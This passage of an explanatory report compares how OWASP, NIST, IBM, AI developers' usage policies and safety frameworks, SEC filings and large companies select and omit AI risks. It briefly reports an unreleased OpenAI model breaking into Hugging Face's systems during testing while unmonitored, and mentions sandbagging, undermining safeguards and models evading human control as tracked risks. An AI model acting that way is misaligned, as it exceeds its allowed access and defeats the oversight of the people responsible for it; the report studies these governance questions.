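| AI welfare | No | No | No |
| Multi-agent risks | No | No | Yes |

NIST's profile covers 11 types and parts of five more. OWASP's language-model list covers three and parts of four more, and the agentic list covers four and parts of five more. Some of these classifications are debatable. Excessive agency, third on the language-model list, doesn't fit neatly into any type in the MIT taxonomy and is counted here under robustness. NIST's entry on unvetted components could arguably count as governance failure.

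NIST's list omits misalignment and multi-agent risks, both of which OWASP's agentic list includes. The OWASP lists omit environmental harm, disinformation campaigns and the use of AI to make weapons. They cover attacks on AI systems and largely leave out the harm people do to others using AI.

Six types are missing from all three: loss of human agency, power concentration, inequality and unemployment, competitive dynamics, governance failure and AI welfare. Two of them, power concentration and competitive dynamics, were among the five that the MIT team's expert panel rated most severe. None of the six is a flaw that one organisation can find in one system and fix, as expected if the availability of a control determines which risks are listed. Scope alone would also explain OWASP's omissions, because its subject is security. It explains less about NIST, which set out to cover generative AI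 across all sectors and included carbon emissions.

### Who pays and who writes

Another possibility is that security lists favour the risks their authors sell products to address. Vendors give OWASP's project money and people. OWASP (2024) named eleven inaugural sponsors, including Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and Lakera. Sponsors pay between $7,500 and $35,000 a year, according to OWASP's price list, and get promotion in return, including their logo in every document the project produces. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* states that sponsorship "does not impact project governance".

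The fees are small for most of these companies, and the staff they contribute probably matter more. Steve Wilson, who founded the language-model list, is an executive at Exabeam, a security-software company (OWASP, 2026). The chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, is on the agentic list's review board. Rock Lambros, a member of that list's core team, also works at Zenity, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. Many of the people who know how attackers fool agents work at companies like these, so a project that excluded them would lose much of its expertise.

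OWASP's lists resemble what vendors sell, partly because vendors use the lists to develop their products. In *Top 10 for LLM & Gen AI Project Ranked by OWASP*, Trend Micro tells customers that it sets priorities for its security platform to address the OWASP entries. Fujitsu, a sponsor, uses OWASP's mappings to develop its scanning tools, according to a statement that OWASP (2026) published in March. Products would therefore come to match the lists even if no vendor had tried to shape them.

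Voters ranked prompt injection, which many vendors sell defences against, far above its place in the incident data, and ranked misinformation far below its place. Voters with something to sell might do this, but so might honest security specialists, who are used to thinking about attackers, because misinformation often has none. Splitting the ballots by employer could help separate the two explanations. If engineers at banks ranked prompt injection as high as vendors' staff did, self-interest would be a poor explanation.

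OWASP mainly advises developers to assume that somebody will fool the model and to limit what the model can reach. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the advice is awkward for a company that sells only input filters but good for one that sells access controls.

### IBM's atlas as a test

IBM sells AI governance software and makes tools for detecting harmful output, but its AI Risk Atlas covers more than security. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Risk Atlas* that IBM built on a white paper by its AI Ethics Board and drew the risks from earlier research, real cases and experts. The atlas groups risks by whether they arise in a model's input, its operation, its output or outside the technology. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that IBM has since added a group for agents.

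IBM's non-technical group includes entries for impacts on jobs, the environment and cultural diversity. No detector can stop a customer from replacing its staff, so the simplest version of the self-interest theory, that vendors list only risks they can sell a fix for, does not hold for IBM.

Commercial interest may still have influenced IBM's atlas in a subtler way. IBM uses the atlas to start conversations with companies that are considering deploying AI. Bagehorn and colleagues say a customer can also document the risks that don't apply to it, to help show that it governs AI properly. A long list gives the customer more to document, and IBM sells software for doing so. But the atlas would probably look much the same if IBM had only wanted to be thorough, so its length is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

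IBM's help varies more from risk to risk than the list suggests. Its tools link risks to recommended actions from NIST and to detectors, such as its Granite Guardian models, which screen for social bias and prompt injection, among other things. None of NIST's twelve entries is about jobs, so a customer worried about job losses will probably find less help in NIST's actions than one worried about prompt injection.

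The atlas also maps its risks to those on other lists, including NIST's, OWASP's and MIT's. In a November 2025 demonstration, the software loaded 556 risks in all. These mappings save work, but they can hide omissions. IBM's entry on human exploitation concerns the pay and conditions of people who help train AI. IBM files it as a narrower case of NIST's entry on obscene and abusive content, possibly because some of these workers have to look at such material. A compliance manager who followed the link could conclude that NIST covers working conditions, but NIST's definition mentions only obscene and abusive images.

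*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out that sorting risks by origin also makes them harder to match to laws, because regulators sort by type of harm. It calls IBM's atlas one of the most "operationally serious" published frameworks, but that praise counts for somewhat less because the Eticas taxonomy is now part of IBM's toolkit.

### When a short list is enough

OWASP can reasonably leave unemployment off its lists. The engineers who read them can revoke an agent's access to a database but have no say over whether the company lays off its call-centre staff. Each list has only ten places, so an entry on jobs would displace a risk those readers could fix. According to Invicti, OWASP says that neither top ten alone covers even the full range of security risks.

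This defence works as long as the list stays with the people it was meant for. Some developers of AI benchmarks build their tests around published lists. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vendor's glossary, mentions that security teams also use the lists to document AI risk for auditors and boards. Directors decide on layoffs and are responsible for discrimination claims and how the company treats the public. If the only AI risk document they see is a security team's top ten, those subjects may never come up. The glossary shows only that the lists reach boards, and some directors will know how narrow the lists are.

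A security team could check the program that ranks job applicants against all twenty OWASP entries and find that it keeps data private, resists prompt injection and has only the permissions it needs. The program could still rank older applicants lower because the firm's past recruiters did. Neither OWASP list has an entry on discrimination, so a report based on them could be accurate on every point and still omit the harm that would matter most to the applicants. NIST's profile and IBM's atlas both include bias, so a board that asked for either would see the subject listed.

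## What AI developers forbid and what they test for

Neither OWASP list has an entry on discrimination, and AI developers can forbid it without listing it among the dangers they test for. In 2024 Google's usage policy banned content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly over protected characteristics, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. A recruiter who used a Google model to push older applicants down a ranking would probably have broken that rule. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which names the dangers the company tests its models for, has no entry on discrimination.

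Usage policies apply to customers and safety frameworks apply to models, so a risk can appear on one list but not the other, and some appear on neither.

### What customers may not do

For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, researchers read the 16 usage policies and eight government documents line by line. They didn't use language models, because a model might invent an entry. They identified 314 detailed categories of risk, grouped under the 45 mid-level ones.

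The count of 314 categories overstates how many different things worry developers and governments. It includes 72 privacy categories, which pair every kind of violation with every type of sensitive data. Another 60 categories pair every kind of discriminatory act with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as age, caste and pregnancy. These pairings make up 42% of the total, so the mid-level categories are a better guide to what the policies cover.

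The researchers combined the 16 documents into 13 sets. OpenAI has one set for 2023 and one for 2024, while Meta, Google and DeepSeek each have one for their online services and one for a downloadable model, so these four companies count twice. The table shows how many sets covered each of several mid-level categories.

| Category | Policy sets covering it (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Privacy violations; misuse of sensitive data; harassment; other crimes | 13 |
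| Celebrating suffering; paid sexual content; child sexual abuse | 12 |
| Violating specific rights, such as intellectual property | 7 |
| Autonomous unsafe operation | 6 |
| Offensive language; disrupting social order; unfair market practices; fraudulent schemes | 2 |
| Non-consensual nudity; discouraging democratic participation | 1 |
| Disempowering workers | 0 |

Most of the widely banned acts are things one person does to another with a single output, and many are already illegal. A developer can often spot them in a customer's requests and close the account. Autonomous unsafe operation means letting an AI system run something risky with no person checking its decisions. It depends more on how a customer designs a product. The developer may never see that design, which could explain why fewer than half the sets mention this kind of use.

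Baidu is the only company whose policy does not mention child sexual abuse. Its general ban on unlawful activity probably covers the subject, so the omission is unlikely to mean that Baidu considers it minor or was unaware of it.

Policies that share a category can still ban different things. The researchers counted 11 forms of harassment, from bullying to publishing someone's private details, and no company named more than six. In the "celebrating suffering" category, Cohere banned belittling the victims of violent events, Mistral banned denying well-documented events such as the Holocaust, and DeepSeek and Baidu banned whitewashing acts of war.

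The researchers also found that developers often ban more, and in more detail, than regulation requires. That counts against the idea that developers list only what the law forces them to. But a ban on customers' behaviour places little burden on the developer, since customers have the duty to comply and the developer gains grounds to cut off those who don't.

Developers revise these policies often. OpenAI, for example, removed its entries on violence and warfare, and Anthropic now publishes a new version every year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes the version in force since November 2026. Most changes clarify existing rules. One new section gathers the bans on deceptive campaigns previously spread across the rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic added it after catching state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using its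 Claude models to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

Anthropic also added controls for physical actions that Claude takes on its own, a category close to the one that only six of the 13 sets covered in 2024. Another addition deals with abusive behaviour towards the models. Few risk lists mention AI welfare, so this is unusual in a contract, although a company can ban abuse of its models without believing that they can suffer.

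### What gets a danger into a safety framework

Anthropic's section on deceptive campaigns grew out of misuse that had already happened. Safety frameworks mostly deal with disasters that have not happened, so their authors need some other way to choose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) states its scope rule openly. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, some of which it drew from Meta's framework:

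1. Plausible: OpenAI can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
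5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

A biased hiring tool would not meet OpenAI's criteria, because employers could discriminate without AI in 2021 and the harm in any one case is far below the threshold. Mass unemployment might cause enough damage, but it would probably arrive over years, governments could respond to it, and no test of a model before release would measure it. OpenAI discusses neither example. Both conclusions follow from its criteria, though someone who expected very sudden job losses could dispute the second.

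Google DeepMind and Anthropic use looser wording to similar effect. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities the model would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns catastrophic risk, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". All three rules suit harms that someone can trace from one capable model to one disaster better than harms that build up over millions of ordinary uses.

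OpenAI has a second list of severe dangers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The table compares both OpenAI documents with the current frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Research" means OpenAI studies the danger but has set no threshold for it.

| Danger | OpenAI, Preparedness (April 2025) | OpenAI, Governance (May 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
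|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Named, no threshold | No | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Threshold | No | Threshold |
| Manipulating beliefs and behaviour | No | Named, no threshold | No | Threshold, exploratory |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Under loss of control | Threshold | Threshold |
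| Misalignment or loss of control | Research | Threshold, mostly exploratory | Threshold | Threshold |

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for AI research partly makes up for this, because Anthropic reasons that faster AI progress could very quickly bring on all the other threats, and more. The company still listed the July version as current in early December 2026.

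None of the four documents has an entry for privacy, toxic content, environmental harm or jobs. None has one for power concentration either, though Anthropic's policy comes closest. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. At that threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with the models. This makes it unlikely that Anthropic wanted only to deflect attention from itself. However, the recommendation is to the industry as a whole, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers don't.

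### How well developers explain their omissions

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a research group that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted subjects: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if a company's framework did not mention it, to 100%, if the framework addressed it in an exemplary way.

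Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for identifying risks was 16%. OpenAI scored highest at 32%, then Anthropic at 26% and Meta at 23%, while Microsoft, Naver and Cohere each got 7%. Low scores were to be expected because Stelling and colleagues compared a young field with industries that have decades of experience. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have done better by copying their competitors.

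The most useful criterion for interpreting omissions was whether a company explained why it had excluded a danger. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on it. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but did not show how the excluded risks failed to meet them. Cohere did give a reason for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI. It called the studies of such dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", a specific claim that readers can dispute.

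Meta's framework at the time covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It omitted loss of control, persuasion and nuclear risk. Yet SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall, just above the 20% for Google DeepMind, the only company to cover all four domains SaferAI looked for. Meta gained marks for describing concrete scenarios, such as a model that breaks into a fully updated corporate network with no human help. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases that left it free to decide later. The scores therefore depend on firm commitments as well as breadth. AI Lab Watch, which judged a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%.

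There are other reasons for caution about the scores. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers scored the companies' written commitments and could not tell whether the companies kept them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored.

xAI's framework shows what a reader can miss by looking only at the final text. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft contained specific capability thresholds, and the version that xAI released in August 2025 did not. In July xAI had released Grok 4, a model that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattacks. Self-interest would predict that timing. But xAI may also have decided that thresholds were too low if a model could pass them without causing a disaster, and the documents alone do not settle it.

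Almost no company had a way to discover dangers that were not already on its list. All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on this. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI set up a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", but its 2025 version scored no better than the other companies' frameworks.

Some developers had no framework to score. Six companies, including Mistral, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but had not. DeepSeek, whose usage policies had the broadest coverage of the nine developers, had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

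### Persuasion, dropped and brought back

OpenAI's first framework included persuasion, the danger that a model becomes very good at changing people's beliefs. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, saying that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that it already banned the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigated influence campaigns. It also said that persuasion did not meet its criteria, without specifying which one.

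Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a subject for research, and called the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the first version.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" in September 2025, meaning the misuse of models to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

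The two companies seem to disagree less about persuasion than about what a list is for. Google DeepMind also says that the harm would unfold fairly slowly and that society could defend itself, and it gives this as a reason not to demand very costly security for such models. Under OpenAI's rule, a harm that unfolds slowly and allows for repair fails the fifth criterion and is left off the list. OpenAI did not say that persuasion failed this criterion, but it is the most likely one.

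In May 2026, manipulation returned in the document that OpenAI wrote for regulators. The EU Code of Practice names manipulation as a risk to address. OpenAI's document also uses a much lower threshold than the company's own framework. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while the framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

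Legal pressure led OpenAI to restore its entry on manipulation, but the entry has little content. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples, each for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It has no tiers for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing a model beforehand.

So OpenAI had not overlooked persuasion. The difficulty of testing for it probably explains part of the omission, though Google DeepMind wrote a threshold anyway, if a vague one. Self-interest is also possible, since a persuasion threshold could hold back a chatbot that people enjoy talking to. But that motive can't explain why the two companies differ, because Google also sells chatbots and chose to add the entry.

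### Other additions and removals

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the dangers it tracks to those it only researches, for two reasons. First, a would-be bomb maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment that a model cannot supply. Second, much of the knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The first reason is about how likely the harm is, and the second is about whether OpenAI can measure it. Neither implies that a nuclear explosion would be minor. Google DeepMind still includes nuclear weapons in a threshold covering all four types of weapon, which suggests that it accepts a less precise test.

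In the same revision, OpenAI split up its category of "model autonomy". It made AI that improves itself a tracked danger. It made the abilities to act for long periods without human direction and to survive and replicate subjects for research, because it thought its account of how they would cause harm was not mature enough. It also added to the research list undermining safeguards and sandbagging, when a model underperforms on a safety test. A critic welcomed the new attention to misaligned models inside the company in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, but thought the document was not "much of a commitment".

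A risk can also lose its own section in a developer's framework and still be covered. In April 2026 Google DeepMind merged its section on misalignment into one that also covers AI research. It had described its work on misalignment as exploratory, but it now has a threshold for models that might be aware enough of their situation, and stealthy enough, to undermine human control. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, approves of the earlier trigger but calls the threshold's definition "notably vague". The reviewer could not tell which tests would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

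Anthropic's largest change was to what it commits to doing about the risks on its list. Under earlier versions, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic now sets out its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow unilaterally. It must also publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

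When an entry could force a company to stop work, the company had a reason to leave it out, so its presence was fairly strong evidence that the company took the danger seriously. An entry that leads to a report and a plan is less of a burden to add, so it is weaker evidence of the company's priorities, even though the reports may contain far more information about the danger itself.

### The argument over short lists

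Developers argue that a short list concentrates effort. Anthropic says it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most "rather than expand it to address every obligation we face", and points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) says its thresholds identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment.

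Events in 2026 give this argument some weight. In August OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, the higher of its two levels. At that level, its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. The company also began monitoring that adds roughly 20% to computing costs. In September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. Few companies would accept such delays and expense for each of 24 types of risk.

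The events of August also gave critics an argument. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names the break-in and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that led to its new safeguards. OpenAI also decided to rewrite its framework, which it said no longer suited the systems it was building.

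Mowshowitz had argued in 2025 that defending only against threats a company can describe in detail was "doomed", especially for autonomous models. The break-in fits that warning, since OpenAI had classed long-range autonomy as a subject for research. But OpenAI already listed cyberattacks as a tracked danger, and listing them did not prevent the break-in. OpenAI misjudged the model's ability, so a longer list might not have helped.

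A stronger objection is that moving a risk to another document changes what the company does about it. OpenAI's rules against political manipulation let it act against a customer once it has noticed the misuse, but they don't require it to measure how persuasive a model is before release, or to hold the model back if the results are alarming. The same objection applies to any other risk that a developer leaves to its usage policy.

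Companies could answer part of the criticism with little extra work by explaining their choices better. A company could keep its list short and add a page on each serious danger it considered but left out, naming the criterion that the danger failed. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company does this.

Explanations would matter most for risks that neither list covers. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with a model that works as advertised, the company has broken none of the usage policies in the 2024 study, and the model has crossed no threshold in the frameworks in the table. The staff are harmed because the product does what customers bought it for, without a misbehaving customer or a dangerous model.

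Competitive dynamics, which the MIT team's expert panel rated as severe as any other risk, has no threshold in these frameworks either. It appears instead as a reason to change other commitments. Anthropic says it could not promise to act alone because a careful developer that paused might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that overall risk does not rise meaningfully and that OpenAI announces the change and stays more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers whether other public models are already as capable and less well protected. Developers would find it hard to write a threshold for this risk because they would have to measure the behaviour of AI companies, including their own, and their tests measure models.

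## What companies tell investors and the public

The safety frameworks include no threshold for competition between AI companies, but the companies write about it at length for investors. They usually warn that they could fall behind, and hardly any say that the race itself could lead developers to release unsafe systems. Securities law explains much of this, because it requires companies to disclose what could hurt their business or their shares.

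### How securities law selects risks

Every public company in the United States files an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The report's "Risk Factors" section must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, shareholder lawsuits or criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). In fiscal year 2024 the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. Shareholders have sued companies for saying too little about the risks of their AI.

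Under the materiality test, a harm counts only for what it could cost the company. Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice. The company would list the lawsuit, bad publicity and new regulation that might follow, if they could cost enough to matter to an investor, but not the injury itself. If its lawyers expect none of these, they can leave the injury out altogether.

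Liability also discourages companies from admitting some problems, because people who sue over a biased product can quote the company's admission that it is biased. The SEC punishes exaggerated claims about AI as well, which it calls "AI-washing", and it has charged Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over misleading statements about an AI product. Lawyers who have to avoid omitting risks, exaggerating and admitting faults will often settle for a general sentence about what AI might do.

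### Thirty thousand annual filings

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University collected more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for the reporting years 2020 to 2024. They used software to search for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot" and record where in the filing each one appeared. They checked a random sample of 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI.

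In the 2020 filings, 4% of companies mentioned AI in the risk section. In the 2024 filings, 43% did, about seven times the 2022 share. Mentions in the section where companies describe their business rose more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. By 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, while only 7% did the reverse.

Some companies in that 26% were probably warning about other people's use of AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers were becoming more sophisticated with tools that include AI. Other companies may have added a sentence about AI because the SEC had asked for better disclosure, or because their competitors had one. A keyword search can't distinguish a considered warning from a copied one. The average company wrote only 2.7 sentences about AI risk in 2024, while risk sections at the largest US companies average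 about 13 pages.

The researchers read the 2024 filings of 50 companies to see which AI risks they described. They chose the ten largest US technology firms, 20 companies at random, and another 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. On average, a filing had 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competitive risks, five on harms to society and two on damage to reputation. A sentence could count in more than one category.

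The legal entries were mostly about unclear rules, compliance costs and intellectual property. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned investors that the EU's AI Act, which is meant to protect people from AI, could bring extra costs and penalties.

Among harms to society, companies most often named cyberattacks and fraud by other people, followed by their own privacy and security problems. About 30% of companies in the random and large technology groups mentioned discrimination or toxic content. None of the 50 companies mentioned environmental harm from AI, job displacement, dangerous capabilities, multi-agent risks or the pollution of the information ecosystem.

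Materiality would explain several of these omissions. An employer that replaces staff with software expects to save money, so it has nothing to disclose unless a strike, a lawsuit or a new tax might follow. The omission of dangerous capabilities is harder to explain, because Alphabet, one of the ten technology firms, plainly knew about them. Its Google DeepMind laboratory was already testing models for such dangers. Alphabet's lawyers may have thought any loss to investors was too remote to be material, or too awkward to describe.

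Fifty companies are too few to show that no company discloses these risks. If one company in ten named job displacement, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time. The other 30 were not a random sample of companies in general.

The large technology firms also tended to attribute harms to faulty outside data or to people who misused their models, and rarely to their own part in building the systems. Meta, for example, said it "may not have insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" using its AI. When these firms did mention bias or inaccuracy, they usually did so in general or hypothetical terms. Companies outside the technology sector mentioned AI's technical limitations more often in their filings. A company that buys AI can attribute the technology's flaws to its supplier, so this difference could reflect liability as much as awareness.

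### What the largest companies say anywhere

A company that leaves environmental harm out of its 10-K might still discuss it in a sustainability report, which is less restricted to what is material to investors. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues therefore searched everything that 200 of the world's largest listed companies had published. They chose the 100 largest by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900.

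They searched each company's website in early 2026 and used an AI agent to look for more documents. In June they emailed 178 companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The final set had 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model marked passages that seemed to acknowledge any of the MIT taxonomy's 24 risk types, and a person then checked each company's result for each risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response.

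Even by that lenient test, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. These omissions partly reflect differences between industries. Software, media and telecoms companies in the top 100 acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, while a group made up largely of mining, food and heavy manufacturing companies averaged 0.6.

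Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described at least one measure to reduce AI risk, while 68 acknowledged at least one of the 24 risks. At least three companies therefore described precautions without naming any of the risks, so a company that names none may still be taking precautions.

Top-100 companies acknowledged 2.9 risks on average, while documents in the 2025 revision of the MIT repository, most of them by researchers, covered eight. If companies differed from researchers only in listing fewer risks, they would mention each risk about 36% as often. The table compares that prediction with the actual counts.

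| Risk type | Share of documents in the MIT repository | Companies expected, of 100 | Companies that acknowledged it, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 23 | 41 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 57% | 21 | 35 |
| Power concentration | 41% | 15 | 0 |
| False information | 37% | 13 | 16 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 9 | 4 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 8 | 0 |

Brevity can't explain the two zeros, and secrecy is a poor explanation for most of the companies. Only 13 of the 100 develop general-purpose AI, and they have the most obvious reason to avoid talking about power in the hands of AI companies. An oil producer or a food manufacturer has little to hide on the subject and could lose out if a few AI suppliers came to set the prices it pays. Those companies didn't mention it either. They may not have thought of it, or may have treated dependence on suppliers as an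 ordinary business risk unrelated to AI.

The figure for competitive dynamics is zero, even though companies write a lot about competition, because the competitive risks in the 10-K filings were falling behind, losing customers to AI start-ups and having to spend heavily to keep up. The MIT type covers the risk that the same race leads to rushed, unsafe products that hurt people. One company in the random sample of smaller firms did acknowledge that risk.

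Most of the 35 companies that acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks were probably warning that criminals could use AI to break into their networks. That warning is enough to count, because the MIT taxonomy puts malware and biological weapons in a single type of risk.

Among the 13 general-purpose developers, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. Developers can already be sued over discrimination under laws that long predate AI, while few people have sued over misalignment as such. Developers' safety frameworks often cover misalignment, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why so few acknowledged it. The search may also have missed technical documents for researchers in which some developers described the problem.

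### Whether companies name the worst risks

Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' acknowledgements with the severity ratings from their expert panel, using Spearman's rho, which measures how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relationship. For 23 risks, excluding AI welfare, rho was −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 0.28.

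The researchers call severity and acknowledgement uncorrelated, but the interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28. The low end would mean that companies clearly favour milder risks, as they might if they avoided alarming subjects, and the high end that they lean slightly towards more severe ones. With only 23 risks, the data can't show whether companies avoid severe risks or ignore severity, but they do make it unlikely that companies follow the experts' ranking closely. Many of the severity scores are also nearly tied, so part of the experts' order is noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero.

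The researchers repeated the calculation with the panel's ratings for a world that takes practical precautions and got a rho of −0.26, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.20. This correlation is also slightly negative, but it adds little evidence because it comes from the same companies and panel.

Two other comparisons give more support to the materiality explanation. The panel had rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk, including how much the industry itself would be harmed. Among the top 100, the share of companies that acknowledged a risk was 7.4 percentage points higher for each extra point on that five-point scale (95% interval 4.0 to 10.8). The panel had also rated how responsible each kind of company was for addressing a risk, including how much harm those companies cause. Those ratings had no apparent relationship with what companies acknowledged.

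So companies seem to respond more to what AI could do to them than to what they could do with it. Part of the first result may arise because technology firms, which the panel considered among the most vulnerable to most risks, say more about AI generally. Even among companies in industries rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, 77% of the possible acknowledgements were missing.

The study measured only what companies publish, so it could miss risks that a bank manages carefully without reporting, and count risks that a bank reports but does nothing about. The sample also leaves out unlisted developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and some companies will have published more since early 2026. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the data collection or analysis. Some of the organisations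 that fund the wider MIT programme are among the companies studied. Bias towards these sponsors is less of a worry because the results are unflattering to big companies. The researchers have a separate interest in the findings, because they recommend a reporting scheme that would start from their own expert panel.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic has written risk lists for different readers, which allows a comparison that wasn't possible in either study. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Its *S-1*, the registration form for that sale, includes a prospectus that lists the company's risk factors. The SEC doesn't vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus, so the risk factors are the company's own account.

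The risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to the Associated Press report *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the list, compared with 15,600 for Meta's IPO.

Many of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 concern ordinary matters such as keeping staff, relying on a few large customers and paying for computing power. But Anthropic also warns that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and says that people "within our organization" share this concern. It says that more autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale with nobody intervening. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports another warning that the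 whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The prospectus also covers power concentration, which none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. Anthropic writes that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries", with effects on trust and geopolitical stability. However, it attributes this risk to AI in general and does not name itself as one of the companies that might end up with the power.

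Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, treats control of Anthropic as an issue for shareholders. It says that a company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and that a separate trust will generally elect a majority of the board. Securities law requires this disclosure because people buying shares need to know that the founders can outvote them. For everyone else, the more important fact may be that so few people will direct a company building very capable AI.

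The table compares how the prospectus describes several harms with how Anthropic's July 2026 safety framework treats them.

| Harm | Route to the investor in the prospectus | Anthropic's safety framework |
|---|---|---|
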